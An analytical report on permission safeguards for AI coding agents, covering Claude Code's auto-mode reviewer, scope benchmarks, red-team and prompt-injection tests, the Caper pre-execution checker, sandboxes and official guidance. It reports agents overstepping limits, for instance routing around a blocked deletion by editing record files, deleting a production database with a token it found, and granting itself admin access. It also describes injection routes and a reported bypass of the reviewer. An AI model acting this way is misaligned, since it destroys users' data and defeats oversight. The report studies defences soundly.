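In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

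Its current documentation sets stricter conditions for permission. The user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. Prohibitions need less detail. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block every push until the user lifts the ban. However, Claude Code stores the ban only in the conversation, and condensing a long session can remove it. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

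Auto mode has changed in other ways since March. The default reviewer is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, even if the user asks. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the reviewer whether there is any. Anthropic hasn't published new figures for the 52 overeager actions, so the effect of these changes on the 17% is unknown.

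### What auto mode hides from its reviewer

The reviewer in auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the tool results, although someone checking a colleague's work would normally want both.

The agent's prose could persuade the reviewer. An agent trying to delete a branch might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that the branch certainly belongs to the agent. Anthropic wants the reviewer to judge the agent's actions rather than its justifications for them.

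Prompt injections enter through tool results. A web page that can redirect the agent might also redirect a reviewer that reads it. The reviewer can often judge a command without reading the page. For example, sending the contents of `.env` to an unknown server is wrong whatever prompted it. A separate program scans tool results for signs of an injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the text before the agent reads it.

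Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. It did worse on the overeager actions when it received the agent's prose and the tool results as well. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

Hiding the results can also leave the reviewer without information it needs. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4127. The number came from an earlier query, which also listed each job's owner. Without that list, the reviewer can't check whether the job is the user's. Codex gives its reviewer the tool results and lets it run read-only checks, so it could find the owner. However, hostile text in those results could also reach the reviewer.

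### When the user hasn't stated the limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for operations work, such as canceling jobs and cleaning up old branches or build artifacts. Each request makes the goal clear but leaves the exact targets or the acceptable risk open. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Some of these went beyond the intended scope, and auto mode let through 81% of those.

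Part of the explanation is that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode normally allows without sending them to the reviewer. When the usual command for deleting artifacts wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the artifacts. In the clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the out-of-scope actions.

On the 160 actions it did review, the model still missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. It blocked about 30% of each kind, so its decisions were almost no help in telling them apart.

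Ji and colleagues point out that this is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different actions. Anthropic's test used 52 actions that someone at the company had already recognized as wrong, whereas the benchmark consists entirely of unclear requests.

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues published a follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, another coding agent. They set Codex to seek approval even for changes inside its sandbox, which it does not do by default. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%.

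Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. One request, for example, asked the agent to delete old experiment artifacts for a range of tickets. According to the benchmark's answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own artifacts, but the request didn't mention this. A reviewer could have discovered that an artifact belonged to a colleague and still not have known that deleting it was out of scope.

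Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to each request in a single sentence and gave the reviewers the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed: before | After | Legitimate actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from the first run because the reviewers don't always give the same answer. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three rounds. This variation also makes it impossible to tell from these tests whether auto mode has improved since April.

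The agents benefited from the extra sentence even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Stronger reviewer models helped much less. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 actions with the standard model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code counts as a block.

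Users can apply this by writing "delete only my own artifacts, and only in the test environment" instead of "delete the old artifacts". They can put lasting limits in `CLAUDE.md`, which auto mode's reviewer reads. In the experiment, though, the added sentences were complete because they came from the answer key. A real user has to think of the limits first, and often notices a missing one only when a prompt for the wrong action appears. Manual approval is valuable because it lets users apply this unstated knowledge, provided they read the prompt.

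Two kinds of error remained after the limits were clear. Codex's reviewer sometimes recognized that the user hadn't authorized an action but approved it because the likely damage was small. In one round, it did this with 16 of 30 actions that it rated as poorly authorized and medium risk. Reviewers also made errors when they couldn't see tool results. In a separate test that put ten model configurations through the same procedure, reviewers that knew the limits missed 60% of the wrong job cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them.

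That is a strong argument against hiding tool results, at least for commands that identify their target only by a number. Anthropic found the opposite, but it added the agent's prose and the results together, so the prose may have caused the harm. However, Yang and colleagues didn't test results containing hostile text, which is the main reason for hiding them. Passing on only a few verified facts, such as a job's owner, might give most of the benefit with less exposure to hostile text.

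### Anthropic's evidence from August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published evidence from both real sessions and attacks. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison lacks random assignment, and it also leaves out the share of sessions in each mode that the safety systems flagged, which could reverse the result. If the systems flagged one in a thousand manual sessions and three in a thousand auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Auto-mode sessions might well be flagged more often, since the agent can work longer without stopping. The data are consistent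 with auto mode preventing harm but can't establish that it does.

Anthropic also cites Gusto, a company where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But false blocks alone could produce that figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block.

The tests with deliberate attacks are more informative. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested the reviewer, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

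The results on unseen attacks matter most, because a reviewer can improve on known examples without getting better at anything else. On unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stricter reviewer also blocked more harmless actions, and it warns that the 7% miss rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

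For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex on 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

| Agent and model | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, average of its latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

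The absence of successful attacks in auto mode is very little evidence of how well its reviewer works. Even in bypass mode, the Claude models resisted more than 99.9% of the attacks by themselves, which left the reviewer almost nothing to stop. The Codex results are better evidence that safeguards around the model can help, since attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as with full access. However, Auto-review also keeps the sandbox, so the lower rate can't be attributed entirely to the reviewer.

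The comparison between vendors has further limits. Anthropic paid for it. Trajectory Labs supplied its own connection to the browser, so the test left out safeguards built into the vendors' browser extensions. The test also used versions from July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Fixed scenarios also can't show what happens when someone looks for a weakness in one product. On August 26, less than two weeks after the default changed, the researcher Rehberger reported getting past auto mode with Opus 5 in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the response to Rehberger pointed to operating-system isolation combined with network control. That is sound advice, since a sandbox without network access doesn't depend on a model recognizing the attack.

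### Caper runs the command before judging it

A reviewer with complete instructions can still approve a harmful command if the command's text doesn't show what it does. In auto mode, checking `git status` provides one useful fact but can't show what a Makefile will delete. Caper, which Wu and colleagues released in October 2026, shows what a command does by running it first. They illustrated it with the two versions of `make clean`.

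The agent works in a container without network access. When it proposes a command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command there and records what it does, while withholding the output from the agent. Caper condenses the record into a report of the files that changed, any passwords or keys the command read, the connections it attempted and the output it produced. On one benchmark the typical report was 0.9 KB long, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record.

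A separate model reads the report along with the task, the conversation and the command. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output, so the command runs only once. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`, a command that also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only the script, which left the tables intact.

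Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 software tasks in which the obvious way to carry out the request does harm, such as leaking a key or weakening a security setting. YoloFS-Ext, which they built from the hidden-damage tests for the YoloFS staging system, has 102 tasks in which a tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a harmless version with the same request and command. The table shows the two existing systems that did best on one of the benchmarks.

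| System | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | None |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

For the auto-mode row, the researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so it doesn't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. But Caper inside Claude Code used the same two models, so the drop from 62.7% to 6.9% shows how much the new approval method helped. The comparison is less fair to YoloFS, because its figures include damage to staged files that a user could still reject.

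In another test, Caper's reviewer worked without a report of the command's effects. It let harm through in 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. It blocked fewer of them only when the report contained effects observed by running the command.

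The 1.0% is one harmless twin out of 102, in small projects where the harm was always the loss of a file unrelated to the request. Real work contains more doubtful cases. On SABER, Caper blocked 23.7% of commands, and the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks, compared with 57.4% without any approval. SABER has no harmless twins, so the number of unnecessary blocks is unknown.

Caper adds about half a second to each approved command, on top of the roughly three seconds the reviewer takes to decide. A developer would notice the delay in a session with hundreds of commands, though it is still faster than waiting for a person.

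The report also describes only one run. A program can behave differently later, depending on the date, chance or its surroundings, and a hostile program could detect the sandbox and delay the damage. An attacker could also split the harm across several commands that look harmless individually, or plant text that ends up in the report. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper in these ways.

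Caper turns off the network because it can't undo anything outside the container. This limits what its report can show about remote systems. If the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had worked under Caper, the report would have listed an attempt to connect to Railway, but not the data that the request would have destroyed.

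## The safeguards compared on four tasks

How much harm approval prevents depends on how attentive the person is, while how much a sandbox prevents depends on where the damage would occur. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people and the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected give rough figures for both, which are enough to estimate how much harm each safeguard prevents.

### One hundred harmful commands

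Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful commands. Based on where the damage occurred in the 207 reports of incidents and demonstrated attacks, 58 act inside the project and 42 outside it. The reviewer refuses 13.6% of the commands in each group, the same rate as Anthropic's testers. The sandbox gives commands access to the user's real project and nothing else.

Approval alone stops about 14 of the 100 harmful commands. Of the 86 that run, about 50 damage the project and 36 damage something else. The sandbox alone stops up to 42 and lets the other 58 run. With both, the sandbox stops the 42 and the reviewer stops about 8 of the rest, so about 50 still run, all inside the project.

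| Reviewer's catch rate | Harmful commands that run with approval alone | With approval and the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 95 | 55 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 86 | 50 |
| 80% (a hypothetical expert) | 20 | 12 |
| 89% (Anthropic's model reviewer) | 11 | 6 |

Approval alone does better than this sandbox alone once the reviewer catches more than 42% of harmful commands. The people in Yan's and Wauters's tests caught more than that, but Anthropic's testers caught far fewer. An expert who catches 80% would lose more by giving up approval than by giving up the sandbox. However, few developers can know they are that good, and the sandbox stops its 42% whether or not anyone is paying attention.

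The calculation assumes that the reviewer spots both kinds of command equally well, which is doubtful because a command that names the home directory looks more alarming than one that runs a project script. With both safeguards, the number of commands that run could be anywhere from 44, if all 14 commands the testers caught were inside the project, to 58, if all 14 were outside it and the sandbox would have stopped them anyway. For the expert, the range is 0 to 20.

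It also assumes that the sandbox contains the commands, but even a sandbox without bugs can't do that if the reviewer approves requests to run them outside it. When Zhong and colleagues ran their 11 hidden-damage tasks with Codex, it tried each command in its sandbox, hit a restriction and asked to run the command outside. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do. Suppose that half of the 42 outside commands come back as requests like these, and that the reviewer again refuses only 13.6%. About 18 of them would then run with full access, raising the total with both safeguards from 50 to 68.

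Some tasks require access to the same files they put at risk. In one report, an agent installing a Model Context Protocol server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with the user's access tokens. For the installation to succeed, a sandbox would probably have had to give the agent access to that file, so the 42 is an upper limit.

The reports may not be representative either. They describe harm that got past whatever safeguards the user already had, and a lost home directory counts the same as one overwritten file. The numbers are useful for comparing safeguards, but they don't predict how much damage a user should expect.

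A snapshot could restore most of what the remaining 50 commands damage, but it can't undo a leak. Leaks made up 17% of the reported operations, and when the reports are grouped by location, secrets outside the project account for 13%. If those percentages are comparable, perhaps four of the original 100 commands leak something from inside the project, and only a network limit or an attentive reviewer could stop them.

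### Three arrangements for four tasks

The totals combine very different kinds of work, so the table compares three arrangements on four tasks. With approval alone, the agent works on the user's machine, and the user approves or rejects each command that does more than read. With a container alone, the agent works without asking for approval on a fresh clone of the repository, with no secrets and no network access except to a package server. With both, the agent works freely inside the container, and the user approves or rejects anything that has to enter or leave it.

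| Task | Approval alone | Container alone | Both | What the user can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring a trusted project | Can stop wrong edits; misses hidden effects of builds | Protects the real files; a bad patch can still get through | Adds little | The whole project, except work the agent hadn't exported |
| Running an unknown repository | Protects little, because the user doesn't know the code | Protects files and keys; leaves the risk of an escape | Lets the user refuse suspicious connections | Nothing to restore, unless the code escapes |
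| Testing against a staging database | Shows the test command but not its queries | Can't connect | Protects production; leaves staging exposed | Staging data, from a separate backup |
| Changing production infrastructure | Can stop a wrong change if the prompt shows it | Can't make the change | Lets the agent prepare and a person apply | Whatever the provider or a separate backup keeps |

### Refactoring a trusted project

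The main danger in a familiar project is a mistake by the agent. A user who reads every approval prompt can catch a wrong edit more easily than a harmful build script, but a large refactoring can produce hundreds of prompts.

The container takes more work at the start, because someone has to build an image in which the tests run. After that, developers spend most of their attention on reviewing the patch. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents write. A team that reviews its code has to read these changes whichever safeguard it uses, so the container adds only the work of building the image.

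For many projects an operating-system sandbox is enough, because it needs no image and a recently pushed commit limits the loss.

### Running an unknown repository

When an agent works on a stranger's project, the user doesn't know the code, and its author may be hostile. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists places where an attacker can plant instructions for an agent, including pull requests, the Git history and files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which agents read for guidance. Auto mode's reviewer also reads `CLAUDE.md`, so hostile text in it might influence both the agent and the model that checks it.

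Approval is weakest when the agent works on an unfamiliar project. The agent usually starts by installing or building the project, which runs code the user hasn't read, and the approval prompt shows only a routine command. The players in Wauters's game missed about half of the attacks that worked this way.

Such code has little to steal in a container without secrets. The container is also easy to set up, since the task needs none of the user's own files. But the user has to keep the agent's login outside it, and a microVM is safer if the code might attack the kernel. Approval then becomes useful for network requests, because even someone who has never read a text-formatting library's code can find it odd that the library is trying to contact an unknown server.

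Afterwards, the user should destroy the container rather than keep it for the next project. *Securing Agentic Workflows*, guidance from Dartmouth College, warns that long-running sandboxes accumulate cached tokens, generated scripts and leftover code, which makes them attractive targets.

### Testing against a staging database

A staging database, which a team shares for testing, may contain real customer data. A throwaway test database is safer for ordinary integration tests, but some faults appear only with the data and settings in staging. To investigate those faults, the agent needs a credential for the staging database, so its container must hold a secret.

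With approval alone, the user can't tell from `npm test` whether the tests empty any tables. The agent can also reach everything else on the machine. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the production database. In a container that held only a staging credential, it wouldn't have found that token.

The container doesn't protect the staging database. A separate backup made just before the tests can restore the data, but restoring it erases any changes colleagues have made since. A backup can't undo a leak of customer records, which is a good reason to replace them with invented ones. Someone has to create a database account limited to staging and schedule the backups. To get prompts only for dangerous operations, such as dropping a table, the team also needs a broker that can recognize them. Without one, the user has to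 approve or reject whole test scripts.

### Changing production infrastructure

A container without credentials prevents the agent from making any change to production, right or wrong. The agent can still write and check the new configuration in the container, and a person can then apply it. Terraform, a program that sets up cloud systems from text files, can list what it would create, change and delete before it does anything. That list is a much better basis for approval than a raw request with a long identifier, but a person has to read it and know which resources matter.

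Sometimes the agent has to work on the live system, for example to investigate a fault. Most of that work is reading information from the system. OpenAI lets its employees' agents run inspection commands outside the sandbox without approval. One such command is `kubectl get`, which lists the resources in a cluster of servers. Employees can then be asked to approve mostly commands that change something.

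Auto mode stopped Claude's actions in two cases at Anthropic. In one, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the other, during a long session, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, so they don't show how many similar actions it missed. A container would have helped little if the task required that access, because the container's limits would have had to allow it.

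Each change takes a lot of attention to review, but there are usually fewer changes than in a refactoring, so a person can reasonably spend five minutes on a command that could take down the company's service.

### What the safeguards cost

Most figures on productivity come from vendors that are promoting their model reviewers. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic didn't assign anyone to auto mode at random, so these people may have already been more productive or had work that suits long unattended runs. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. In the survey, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

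Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, also published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that Codex stopped for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. These figures don't show which product saves more time, because Anthropic measured working time, OpenAI counted stops, and the products ask about different actions. Neither figure measures how much more work people finished.

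Zhong and colleagues provide a more independent measurement. They don't sell a coding agent, though one of them works at Microsoft, which does. They counted how often the user had to respond to each of four products during their 112 routine tasks.

| Product | Responses per task in the project | Responses per task outside it | Tool calls per task overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
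| Codex | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Copilot in the terminal | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Codex's sandbox eliminated prompts inside the project but few outside it. When a command failed in the sandbox, Codex asked the user and ran it again. The repeated calls took computing time and some waiting, but no more of the user's attention. Gemini CLI completed only 75% of the tasks, mainly because its rules blocked access outside the project. The test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, and each task was a single operation, so a careful user in a real session would see many more prompts. The figures for Claude Code describe its approval prompts, not auto mode.

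These measurements don't include the time it takes to build a container image. If that takes two hours, and each approval takes about eight seconds, as it did for Yan's participants, then building the image takes as long as approving 900 prompts, or 18 sessions with 50 prompts each. Someone who works on a project every day would recover that time within a few weeks, or sooner if each interruption disrupts their concentration for more than eight seconds. It would take longer if the image often needs repair. For a single small fix in a trusted project, the image isn't worth building just to avoid prompts.

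### What developers want before they delegate more

Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked their 203 respondents when an agent should check in with them. Sixty-five percent chose before it changes code that is critical, runs in production or affects security, and 57% chose when its instructions turn out to be ambiguous. In both cases, the user may know something the agent doesn't. A sandbox that interrupts only when a command crosses its boundary would miss an ambiguous request that the agent can carry out entirely within the project.

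The researchers also asked what would make developers grant their agents more autonomy. One respondent wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible", and the researchers used these words to sort the answers. Of the 175 responses they coded, 35% asked for agents that show what they do and why, 34% for limits such as permissions and approval checkpoints, and 19% for ways to contain or undo mistakes. Altogether, 59% mentioned at least one of these. Reliability was the most common request, at 66%.

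Sandboxes and approval checkpoints limit what an agent can do, and disposable copies and snapshots make many mistakes reversible, but none of them automatically gives the user a readable account of what the agent did. Only 20% of the respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many of the tools for observing agents may be missing, hard to use or ignored.

Survey answers are a weak guide to behavior. Developers may ask for a check-in before every critical change and then approve it without reading, as many already do with other prompts. Still, the demand for fewer and better decisions is believable because supervision is tiring. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

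### What vendors and government agencies recommend

Vendors and cybersecurity agencies broadly agree that an agent should work within technical limits and that some actions need closer review, but they disagree about how much a model should be allowed to decide.

OpenAI requires its employees to run Codex in a sandbox, through settings they can't override. It wants everyday low-risk actions to run without interruption and higher-risk actions to "stop for review". Auto-review can do this review without a person, and can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorized it clearly enough. Anthropic relies more on its model reviewer and leaves the sandbox optional, but it tells users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

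Some of Anthropic's customers also keep other decisions for people. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works with Terraform, Amazon's cloud or live services. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews comments on colleagues' code before Claude posts them. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Their reluctance to delegate such actions is more significant because Anthropic selected these customers as success stories.

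Government advice gives people a larger role. On May 1, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance (full text on the website of ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency) recommends isolating agents, limiting their privileges and preparing to roll back their changes. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions beforehand, and suggests checkpoints for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

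A separate model reviewer doesn't clearly break that last rule, since it isn't the agent proposing the action. The guidance recommends using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. For high-stakes actions, though, it calls for a person's approval as well as agreement among several agents. Auto mode and Auto-review don't follow this guidance when they approve such an action without asking the user. In Claude Code, an organization can require a person's approval by writing an ask rule for each such command, but only for commands it can identify from their text.

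Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added advice on August 20. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC tells organizations to always run agents in a sandbox, to deny network access by default where possible, and to use credentials with the shortest practical lifetime. For particularly high-risk work, it prefers a disconnected environment with the necessary tools already downloaded. It also wants organizations to be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its connections to the network and the model.

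The NCSC recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses and distinguishes approving actions in advance from monitoring them and stepping in. Monitoring suits a long refactoring in a container, where stopping the agent partway can still save time. It is a poor substitute for approval when a single request can delete a production database. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this interim advice.

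US standards for these systems are also unfinished. NIST, the national standards institute, is developing security controls for what it now calls "super intelligence" systems (the project previously used the term AI). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. After an incident, for example, an organization should verify and strengthen the agent's containment before letting it resume work.

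The six agencies disagree most sharply with Anthropic and OpenAI about which tasks to give an agent at all. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, whatever the safeguards. That advice would usually permit refactoring a trusted project, but it would exclude changes to production infrastructure and tests on a staging database with real customer records. Anthropic and OpenAI allow both with additional review.
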